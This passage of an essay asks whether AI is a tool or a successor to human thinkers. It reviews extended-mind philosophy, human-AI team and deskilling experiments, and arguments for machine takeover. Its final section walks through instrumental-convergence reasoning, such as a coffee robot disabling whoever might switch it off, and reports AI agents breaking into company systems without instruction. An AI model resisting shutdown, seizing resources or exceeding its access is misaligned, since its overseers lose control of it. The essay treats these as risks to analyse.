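Clark and Chalmers were less sure of the fourth condition, that a person must have consciously accepted the information, since people may acquire beliefs without doing so. They thought the internet would usually fail the test unless its user was unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting, a description that now fits many people.

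The standard objection is that depending on something does not make it part of you. A singer may need a microphone, but it is not part of her voice. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) lists Adams, Aizawa and Rupert among the philosophers who have disputed the boundary between being connected to a mind and being part of one. It also notes that much of the practical argument still holds if the tool is only scaffolding. Suddenly taking away Otto's notebook does him serious harm whether or not it is part of his mind.

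The idea of the extended mind offers an answer to the fear of obsolescence. If an AI system can be part of a person's mind, then a mathematician who proves a theorem with it has not been beaten by a machine, because her mind has grown to include the system and its progress is also hers.

Clark has applied the idea to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in 2025 that these systems can in principle be part of how people think. He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", by which he meant being as careful about what we let a machine think for us as we are about what we let into our heads.

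But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, whereas people should check what a language model tells them. A sensible user therefore fails the third condition. She consults the model as she might a knowledgeable friend, and only a gullible user would have it as part of her mind. The fourth condition is also a problem, because Otto wrote down things he had already accepted, while a language model produces sentences its user has never seen.

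One could reply that people will be right to trust AI automatically once it is reliable enough, as they already trust calculators and mathematicians trust Lean. I think this reply works for the third condition, but the more a person accepts without checking, the less of the thinking takes place in that person. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that human thinking may spread into the world but stays centred on the organism, which is "currently the most active element". It also suggests that people might become parts of a machine's extended thinking, which is close to what Licklider called a humanly extended machine. If Otto's notebook wrote its own entries, planned his day and asked him now and then to open a door, it would be more natural to say that Otto extended the notebook.

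Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept that AI is becoming part of the self. They argue that developers cannot make AI safe by constraining it from outside, as though it were a separate agent, and should instead design systems in which the person and the machine regulate each other. They recognise that generative AI, unlike writing or calculators, explains, weighs evidence and makes recommendations, and that people need these same abilities to supervise it. Their proposal makes most sense for a personal assistant. It is less useful when a company sets thousands of agents to work on a problem for days, because those agents may not be part of any human mind.

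Otto also owns his notebook, whereas a company owns the language model and can change or withdraw it without asking the people who think with it. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If they are right, users have a stronger complaint against the company than ordinary customers would, but they are also more vulnerable, because the company can alter part of their minds.

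### Natural evolution and borrowed intelligence

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Terence Tao defend the tool view in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). They call AI a natural evolution of the tools people have always used to create, organise and spread ideas, and they want its development to remain centred on human needs.

Klowden and Tao accept that AI differs from earlier tools. The printing press changed how ideas travelled, but people still had to have the ideas. Typesetting software changed how mathematicians wrote papers, but not the mathematics. AI can now produce the proof, the painting or the theory itself, so a finished work no longer shows that anyone did the thinking once needed to make it. Klowden and Tao call this separation of the work from the thinking unprecedented. It is hard to see how AI can be a natural evolution of earlier tools and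 also break with them so sharply, unless "natural evolution" means only that people built AI for similar purposes. That is true, but it tells us little about how AI will affect its users.

For the medium term, Klowden and Tao suggest dividing the work between a "blue team" that creates new material and a "red team" that looks for mistakes in it. AI is fairly safe on the red team, where people can ignore a bad suggestion, but unsafe on the blue team whenever it produces something the red team cannot check. The rule is sensible, but it permits work like the Riemann proof. Claude wrote most of that proof, and Lean, which Klowden and Tao would accept as a red team, checked it, so nobody had to understand the argument. The rule therefore protects against error but does not ensure that people go on doing the thinking.

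Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026 that a fully autonomous AI could not yet settle deep conjectures, though they warned that this might change, and it soon did. They also considered the possibility that AI would come to match or exceed experts at everything. They rejected the idea that human thought has some indefinable quality no machine could ever share, because its defenders would have to keep shortening the list of things only humans can do. They also rejected the idea that human thought would be worthless in that case, and pointed to chess players who learn from engines that always beat them.

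Klowden and Tao replace these views with a comparison to astronomy. People once thought that the Earth was the centre of the universe, then learned that it is one planet among many, but they still have good reason to care more about it than about Mars. In the same way, human intelligence may be one kind among several, and people can go on caring most about their own. The comparison is attractive, but it abandons the tool view, since Mars is not a tool of the Earth. By the end of the paper, they are describing something more like a neighbour, which may have plans of its own.

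Ken Archer, a product manager for responsible AI at Microsoft, and Harald Wiltsche, a professor at Linköping University, have argued that AI cannot be independent of human thought in this way. Their *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (Microsoft, 2026) starts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of experience. People perceive things that persist through change, such as a cup that remains the same as they walk around it, and describe them with words like "round" or "larger than". Language models learn how these words relate to one another from a vast amount of human writing. In their view, the models are powerful because the text already contains human understanding, and they make things up because they have no experience of the world to correct them. In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, Wiltsche and Archer present AI as a further step in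 extending the human mind, which began with language and mathematics.

Much of this seems right as an account of where AI's abilities come from. But their origin doesn't settle whether AI must remain an extension of human thought, how far its abilities can go, or who will direct them. Children also get their language and most of their ideas from their parents, and some go on to understand things their parents never could.

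Archer and Wiltsche argue that models can extend patterns already in language but lack the understanding that lets people form genuinely new relations between concepts. They regard this as a structural limit that better engineering will not remove. Their article appeared in May, the same month an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, and later that year AI systems settled Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Defenders could say that these proofs only recombined patterns in earlier mathematics. But most human proofs do that too, in some sense, and if every achievement counts as an extension of old patterns, no achievement could count against the claim. Proof checkers can also correct a model's errors in mathematics, and experiments could do the same in chemistry, so experience is not the only source of correction.

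### Libraries, markets and electricity

Some social scientists reach a similar view without making claims about what goes on inside a mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what other people know. A language model summarises what millions of people have written, much as a market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers want.

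The comparison with libraries, markets and bureaucracies is more helpful for understanding a chatbot that answers questions from its training data than a system that finds a proof nobody had written. Markets and bureaucracies resemble the second kind of system more than libraries do, since they can also produce results that nobody planned. But they are a less reassuring comparison, because nobody can opt out of the market or the state as easily as they can stop reading a book, and people have often ended up serving institutions that were meant to serve them.

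Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same year. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected it to change the economy over decades because organisations take a long time to adapt. They distinguished what an AI system can do from the power people give it, and expected more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. They thought a technology could be both normal and important, and offered the phrase "normal technology" partly as a description of AI, partly as a prediction, and partly as advice about how to treat it.

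The advice may be good even if the prediction is doubtful. A technology stays normal in their sense only if people keep deciding what it is for, and they can stop doing so out of haste or laziness as well as because they are defeated. The speed of AI's spread is also a separate question from its eventual role, since machines could replace human scientists even if it took forty years.

### Why the record of past tools settles little

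Many people who call AI a tool rely, openly or not, on a simple argument from history:

1. Every past tool extended human abilities and did not replace human beings.
2. AI is a tool.
3. So AI will extend human abilities and will not replace human beings.

Past machines have replaced some people while extending what others could do. Klowden and Tao recall the Luddites, Nottingham textile workers who attacked the machines that let employers replace them with lower-paid, less skilled people. The historical record therefore supports only the claim that humanity as a whole has so far kept its place. Clarke's reply that the first tool users died out does not change this, because their own descendants replaced them.

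The argument's second line also assumes, without support, that AI is a tool. This is true if "tool" just means something people made, but a tool in that sense might well replace its makers. If "tool" means something that serves its user's ends and that the user can judge and put aside, then calling AI a tool assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

The remaining argument generalises from past cases, so its strength depends on why those cases turned out as they did. Past tools extended people largely because they could do only part of a job. In Licklider's words, the operator supplied "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion". A machine that supplied these too would lack the limitation that made past tools safe to have around. Similarly, ploughs, carts and carriages made horses more useful to people for centuries, but the tractor replaced them.

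An AI agent that chooses its own steps differs in one respect from a notebook, which never decides what to do next. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) holds that a system can extend a person's thinking only if it lacks autonomy, and that otherwise the two are collaborating. But choosing the steps is different from choosing the goal. A plumber decides how to mend a leak and is still working for the householder. Likewise, an AI agent that plans its own work for three days may still be working for a person rather than succeeding them.

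### Three tests

Whether something is a tool or a successor depends on the role it plays, and three questions help to identify that role.

- **Who sets the ends?** With a tool, a person decides what the work is for. A person who approves whatever goal the machine proposes has not really decided anything, so it helps to ask whether the work would have changed if they had wanted something else.
- **Who can judge the result?** A person who cannot tell good work from bad has to take the machine's word for it. Checking that an answer is correct is only part of this. Klowden and Tao imagine an AI that "disproves" Fermat's last theorem by allowing zero as one of the numbers. The proof would pass a formal check, and someone would still have to notice that it answered the wrong question.
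- **Would the work go on if the person left?** Hernández-Orallo and Vold define an extender partly by what the person loses when it is taken away. It is just as revealing to take away the person. If everything then stops, the person was essential, though perhaps only as someone to press a button.

| System | Who sets the ends | Who can judge the result | If the person left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The user | The user, by doing the sum another way | The work would stop |
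| Chess engine | The player who consults it | Anyone can see who won, but even grandmasters may not see why a move is good | It could play against itself, with nobody learning from the games |
| Research assistant model | Mostly the researcher | Experts or a proof checker in some fields, and hardly anyone in others | It might finish the task but would not have a next one |
| AI that runs a laboratory | The owner in outline, and the AI in detail | Outsiders could test a finished product but might not follow the research | It would continue until money or materials ran out |

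A calculator is easy to classify, but the chess engine shows why we shouldn't rely on any one question. An engine plays far better than its user can judge, and it can play without anyone, yet it is plainly a tool. It doesn't decide why anyone plays chess. People who can't judge a machine's work depend on it, as patients depend on surgeons, but dependence alone does not put the machine in charge.

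The best AI systems of 2026 mostly belonged in the third row. Alpöge chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude's early efforts. OpenAI's agents might have finished their Navier-Stokes proof without further help from the company's mathematicians, but the mathematicians had picked the problem. METR's finding that models were still poor at designing useful new tests suggests that habit was not the only reason people kept this role.

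A drug company might give an AI a laboratory and ask it for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The AI would choose the experiments, direct the robots that do them, order supplies and change its approach when something failed. The company could still test the drug on patients and shut the laboratory down. For the company, the AI would be a tool, although a remarkably independent one. If the company then told the same AI, with the same equipment, to do whatever science is most worth doing, the AI would have to decide what is worth doing, which used to be the job of the people who led science. If most laboratories worked this way, and nobody could tell whether the AIs' choices were good, it would be fair to call AI a successor. The owners could still switch it off, at least for a while, but they might not know any better than anyone else when they should.

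This example also shows that the ends test is weakest when people hand over a goal gradually, as they usually do. A researcher asks a model for ten possible projects, then asks which is best, then stops reading the other nine. Gutoreva and colleagues worry that AI shapes what people notice before they begin to deliberate. Each choice would still look like the researcher's own. Comparing her choices with those she would have made without the model might reveal the change, but only if someone had found out beforehand what those would have been.

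### A tool for one person and a replacement for another

The same machine can produce different results on these tests depending on who uses it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold use the example of translation. Someone who pastes in a whole text and uses the output as it is has handed the job to the machine. Someone who knows a little of both languages can let the machine translate the easy sentences, correct its mistakes and work out the hard passages herself, and she may then translate better than either could alone. She could also study its translations until she no longer needed it. One program can therefore replace a person's thinking, extend it or teach her, depending on how she uses it. How these uses affect people's abilities is a question for experiments.

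A thinking machine may also benefit one person and replace another. Licklider's diary shows that he spent some of his hours telling an assistant how to plot his graphs. The computer he hoped for would be his partner, but the assistant would need other work. Engelbart imagined an architect with a computer "clerk" that did the work of draughtsmen. Both men described the machine from the point of view of the person giving the instructions, and most people who praise tools seem to imagine themselves in that position.

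In mathematics, a professor with more ideas than time can use a model to try out dozens of them. The model extends her mind, but it also takes the place of a graduate student who would once have spent a year on one of those ideas, and it does so at almost no cost.

Much therefore depends on who owns the machines and decides what they do. Klowden and Tao compare the companies that build AI to the railroad companies of nineteenth-century America, whose enormous investments gave a few people control over something everyone needed. They would like public AI systems and small models that groups of users run themselves. That would let more people decide what their machines do, but it would not help the student much if the university no longer wanted to hire him.

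## What experiments show about people who think with AI

People who see AI as a tool expect it to extend human thinking. Experiments can test whether a person working with an AI does better than the AI alone. If not, the person adds nothing to the result. Experiments can also test whether people who have used AI are stronger or weaker when they have to work without it. This second test matters because someone who has to check an AI's work needs abilities that do not come from the AI, though a believer in the extended mind might object that it is like judging Otto's memory by hiding his notebook.

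### Human and computer teams in chess

In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer during the game but choose their own moves. He drew the first match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster. "Freestyle" tournaments followed, which people could enter alone or in teams, using any help they liked. In 2005 two American amateurs who were good with chess software won one of these tournaments against a field that included grandmasters. People have since cited such human-computer teams, known as centaurs, as a sign that humans will stay relevant as AI improves.

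The human's role makes the amateurs' success less surprising. In Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen explains that the human's job was to decide which program to trust when the programs disagreed, and that the human did not usually add any chess judgement. That took skill, but it helped only while each program had weaknesses that a person could recognise.

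By 2013 Cowen and others doubted that centaurs had much advantage left. The advantage was hard to measure because only another chess program was strong enough to grade the moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Ken Regan worried about having used Rybka 3 to grade the moves in his earlier study, because many of the teams had played with older versions of Rybka. He began repeating the study with a different program. Tournament results were easier to interpret. In 2017 a program playing alone won a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third.

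People kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may use computers. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In a 2017 game he played a strong new move that people and programs had both missed because it first seemed to lose a piece. In the world final a few years later, he tried a plan too long for the programs to foresee. It took him 37 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn two squares from its starting point. He then realised that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules.

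Edwards won that title with two wins and 14 draws. The Spectator points out that one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from those, only one of the final's other 120 games ended in an ordinary win.

These draws do not prove that the players added nothing. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play perfectly, so nobody can improve much on programs that play almost perfectly. Mathematics has no such ceiling. But a program now also does the human's original job in a centaur team, which was to decide which program to trust. Cowen reports that researchers combined up to ten AI systems, starting with AlphaZero, into one that switches approach when it gets stuck, and it played better than AlphaZero alone.

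### Do people improve on the machine?

Outside chess, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores are spread), but it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If only performance mattered, it would have been wiser to use the better one alone.

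The results behind the average varied widely between tasks. In one study, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people managed 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In the other experiments too, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

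It gets harder for a person to improve on a machine's accuracy as the machine gets better. In nearly all these experiments, a person made the final decision. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the machine raises the score only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. A machine that is right 73 times in 100 leaves 27 errors to find, while one that is right 98 times leaves only two. If a person overrules the second machine five times, the score falls to 97 even if they catch both errors.

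Most of those experiments asked people to choose from a list of options. In the few where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could have been due to chance. This made it reasonable to hope that generative AI would be a better partner.

So far, people working with AI have not, on average, outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. That shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap too much to say that it has grown.

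AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The overall result matches that of the earlier analysis, which is reassuring because the two share almost no studies. The new analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the models in it were probably weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models would help people more, but they would also be harder for people to improve on.

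Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, much as Licklider had proposed. This finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) cites evidence that collaboration also depends on people having an accurate idea of the system's knowledge and abilities.

All these experiments gave people a task that somebody else had chosen and could score. They therefore provide little evidence about a mathematician who picks the problem and leaves most of the proof to the machine, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis. His main contribution was choosing the problem, which these experiments didn't measure.

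### Do experts lose their skills?

To find out whether AI weakens people's skills, researchers need to know how the same people would have done without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect as how well people decide on their own after a period of AI help, minus how well they would have decided if they had never had any, so a negative result suggests deskilling.

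By this measure, a student who improves with AI but would have improved more without it counts as deskilled, even though she has lost no skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word only for the decay of a skill someone already had. The difference matters because the evidence that people lose old skills is much weaker than the evidence that they fail to gain new ones.

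The best-known evidence of skill loss concerns doctors who look for adenomas, which are precancerous growths, during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without AI afterwards. If the cause was lost skill, doctors were missing adenomas in about six more patients per hundred.

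*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists several reasons for doubt. The study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they were likely to have. Adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, mentions some random assignment, but it began only after the four Polish centres had introduced AI, so it does not make the earlier and later patients comparable. An editorial on a different study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that study's results "a reassuring signal".

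### When AI does the exercise

Researchers can randomly assign students to use AI, so the evidence on learning is better. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested AI on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with one that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some without AI.

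KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a test. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as students without AI.

Even a few minutes of help from an AI can affect how people perform without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve a series of fraction problems online and gave some of the participants access to GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone.

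But this experiment was flawed because the researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid being excluded by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, they screened all 667 participants before offering any AI, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent for the AI group against 77 per cent for the others. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems in all three experiments, though the difference in the second could have been due to chance.

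Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. Part of the gap is missed practice, because the people without AI had just worked through about a dozen problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of it may be lower effort, since working something out can feel slow after a run of instant answers. The participants also had little reason to persist, because they could skip a problem without losing pay.

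In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. The AI users were not significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The company sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious interest in this result. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

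Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

| What they asked the AI to do | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
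| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Programmers who left everything to the AI finished only two and a half minutes faster than those who asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves. The groups were tiny, though, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able.

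A well-known 2025 experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues is weaker evidence. According to *Brainrot* (2026), people wrote essays with generative AI, with a search engine or with neither, and the more help they had, the less connectivity their brains showed. Liu and colleagues note that the sample was small. Lower connectivity also does not by itself show lasting damage, since we would expect the brain to do less when the task is easier.

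### When people learn more

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test immediately afterwards, students without AI averaged 56.3 per cent, and those who could use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance could more easily explain this smaller gap.

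Cheating may explain some of the first gain. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules during the immediate test, and excluding those who admitted doing so cut the gain by about half. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

The Turkish experiment probably came out differently because the AI did exercises for the students, who learn from exercises only by doing them. At Middlebury, most students used nearly all of the 35 minutes whether or not they had AI, but those who had it spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching.

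Students who use AI at home can finish their work early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. This was not an experiment, so other changes in those years may have contributed to the declines.

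It also matters whether people ask for hints or answers, but this is hard to prove. In the second fractions experiment, people who had asked the AI for hints later solved 76 per cent of the problems, and people who had asked for answers solved 65 per cent. Those who had the AI but ignored it solved 89 per cent. All three groups had done about equally well on three easy questions at the start, but the people who ignored the AI may still have been better at fractions.

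Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that avoid this problem, because the researchers randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI as a tutor. These learners did better on later tests in four of the experiments, but there was no benefit in the other two. In one of those two, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores, so telling people to use AI well may not be enough.

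*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that teachers can make AI useful. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI aids, including practice tutors, coaches that replied with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would use the aids immediately and which would wait a term.

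In exams without AI, students in the classes that started immediately scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. That would put an average student ahead of about 63 per cent of that group, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. Most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best. It also had no group of instructors who redesigned their courses without AI, so some of the gain may have come from the extra thought instructors put into their teaching.

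The more successful designs generally left learners to do the part they were supposed to learn. Experience may also matter. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, perhaps because the senior lawyers could tell what was good or bad in a draft. The Go professionals who improved by studying strong programs were also experts, and they still had to play their matches alone.

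### What short trials cannot show about a generation

Nearly all these people used AI for minutes or weeks. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that about 70 per cent of 44 earlier studies of AI and learning lasted eight weeks or less, and that a typical group had fewer than 40 students. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors were equally good at preparing people for a graduate admissions test, but it measured only immediate gains. It points out that AI tutors can become outdated before a long study of them is ready to publish.

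The participants had also learned to read, count and argue before they had AI. A trial can show how AI affects people who already have those abilities, but not how it affects a child who relies on it while developing them. Medical researchers use the term "never-skilling" for failing to develop a skill because of such reliance. It could be harder to notice than deskilling, because there would be no earlier performance to compare with. A comparison group would also be hard to find, since children who grow up without AI will probably differ from other children in many ways.

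The instructors in the university trial had mostly learned their subjects before capable AI existed, and they used that knowledge to decide what students should still do for themselves. Future instructors may have learned with AI from the start, and nobody knows whether they will make these decisions equally well.

Most of the trials compare average scores, but research depends on a small number of people who spend ten years or more becoming experts. Those averages could rise even if fewer people chose to become experts. The trials also ended with a test without AI, a kind of test most students still expect to face. If universities and employers stopped requiring people to be able to work without AI, people might stop learning how, however good a teacher the AI was.

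## Whether superior intelligence would lead to machines taking control

People who could no longer work without AI would find it hard to judge what machines did on their behalf, but that alone would not put machines in charge. Turing's step from machines that outstrip people to machines that take control needs three further premises:

1. Much greater intelligence is enough to win control over people.
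2. Machines would seek control, or it would pass to them without their seeking it.
3. People could not prevent this, or would not.

Machines might seize control, as they do in films, or people might hand it over, as Butler expected. The two routes need different evidence. If no machine will ever want power, that answers the fear of seizure, but people could still hand control to machines that don't want it.

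### What happened to the gorillas

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described what he called the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human lineage. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people now decide how much forest gorillas have and whether they survive. Hardly anyone wishes them harm, but loggers, farmers and hunters have endangered them while making a living.

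The comparison with gorillas makes it hard to deny that a more intelligent species can end up controlling a less intelligent one. But it is a single case, and gorillas did not design humans or have the chance to decide against creating them. Russell used the comparison to urge AI researchers to change what they build, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed.

Vinding, who wrote *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, argues against comparisons of this kind in a separate essay, using chimpanzees as the example. He says people differ from chimps mainly in having language, learning from one another and cooperating. These abilities took humans from no science to a great deal of it. In his view, a machine could not repeat that step, though it might predict the motion of the planets slightly better than astronomers do. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail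 to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Since people can, they should be able to understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

This is a good reason to doubt that machines would be as mysterious to people as people are to gorillas, but a weaker reason to think people would stay in control, because people could understand a machine and still be unable to resist it. Anyone can learn the rules of chess and the general principles of a chess program and still lose every game to it. Vinding's explanation of human success may even count against him. If people came to dominate other apes by sharing knowledge and working together, then machines that can copy what they know to a million others in moments would have a similar advantage over people.

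### Whether thinking is enough

The cleverest people seldom govern. Presidents and generals owe their positions to allies, money, luck and the willingness of others to obey. Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" suggests that a machine trying to control a country would also face a practical limit, because it could not fully work out by thought how soldiers, voters and markets would react to unprecedented events. It would have to try things, and some of its failures would be public.

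One reply is that a machine can learn about people more easily than a physicist can learn about particles. Much of what there is to know about persuasion, finance and war is already in books, and a system that talks to millions of people can quickly find out what persuades them. It could also earn money and pay people to do what it cannot.

The events of 2026 give this reply some support. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without any human telling them to, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Software without a body can therefore gain access to things its makers never gave it. But breaking into a company's computers falls far short of controlling a government. Machines in 2026 still depended on people to mine metals, run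 power stations and replace broken parts, and a machine that depends on people in this way cannot easily defeat them.

The premise is more convincing the more time it allows. A clever program probably could not take over the world within days by reasoning alone. A takeover is much more plausible if the machines outperformed people at nearly everything, had spent decades running factories and armies, and tried to take control.

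### How a harmless goal could lead to seizure

The usual argument that machines would try does not assume that they are malicious, or even that they have feelings. A machine's "goal" here is just the result that it reliably acts to bring about. The reasoning, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Bostrom later developed, goes in steps:

1. People give a machine a goal and let it work out how to reach it.
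2. Money, computing power, information and access to other systems help with almost any goal.
3. A machine that someone has switched off, or given a different goal, will not reach the one it has. Preventing this therefore also helps.
4. People hold most of the resources and the off switch. If the machine is able to take these from them, doing so will often be a useful step.

Russell illustrated the third step with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and that it can disable that person without putting the task at risk. It will succeed 99 times in 100 if it leaves the person alone, and every time if it disables them. A robot that only maximises its chance of success will therefore disable the person, even though it has no fear of death and no interest in power.

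The same example shows what would prevent this. Let V be the value the robot places on the coffee, q the chance of someone switching the robot off, and c how bad it considers disabling a person. It will disable the person only if qV is greater than c. If q is 1 per cent, a robot that considers harming someone just a fiftieth as bad as the coffee is good will not do it. But c has to be larger when more is at stake or interruption is more likely, so a machine with an enormously important task and owners who are likely to switch it off would need to care a great deal about leaving them in charge.

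In an interview with the Atlantic in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He said a moderately intelligent AI might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton did not find this very comforting, because current systems mainly try "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

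He added that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often "take control away from us because that's the way to get stuff done". This extends the argument to machines whose goals are good and well worded. A machine might understand exactly what people want, try to provide it, and find that human decision-making was slowing it down. It would leave people in charge only if it valued human control as well as human health and comfort.

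### Pinker and LeCun on the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of this kind confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence helps one get what one wants but doesn't determine what one wants. In his account, humans have both intelligence and a drive to dominate because natural selection is competitive and favored ancestors who dominated their rivals. Engineers don't need to build that drive into a machine. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made the same case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in a 2019 article for *Scientific American*.

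They are right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to rule, and there is no good reason to imagine a superintelligence as a very clever tyrant. But the coffee robot has no such desire either. When Russell put the example to LeCun in 2019, LeCun answered that it would matter only if people brilliant enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them such goals without safeguards. Pinker similarly doubted that a machine could be clever enough to take over the world yet fail to understand that nobody had asked it to.

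In Hinton's example, the machine may understand what someone meant and still not act on it. Similarly, a salesman may understand why his employer pays a bonus for each new account and still open accounts that no customer wants. LeCun's confidence in the designers is the more serious objection because it makes this an engineering question, which evidence can help answer.

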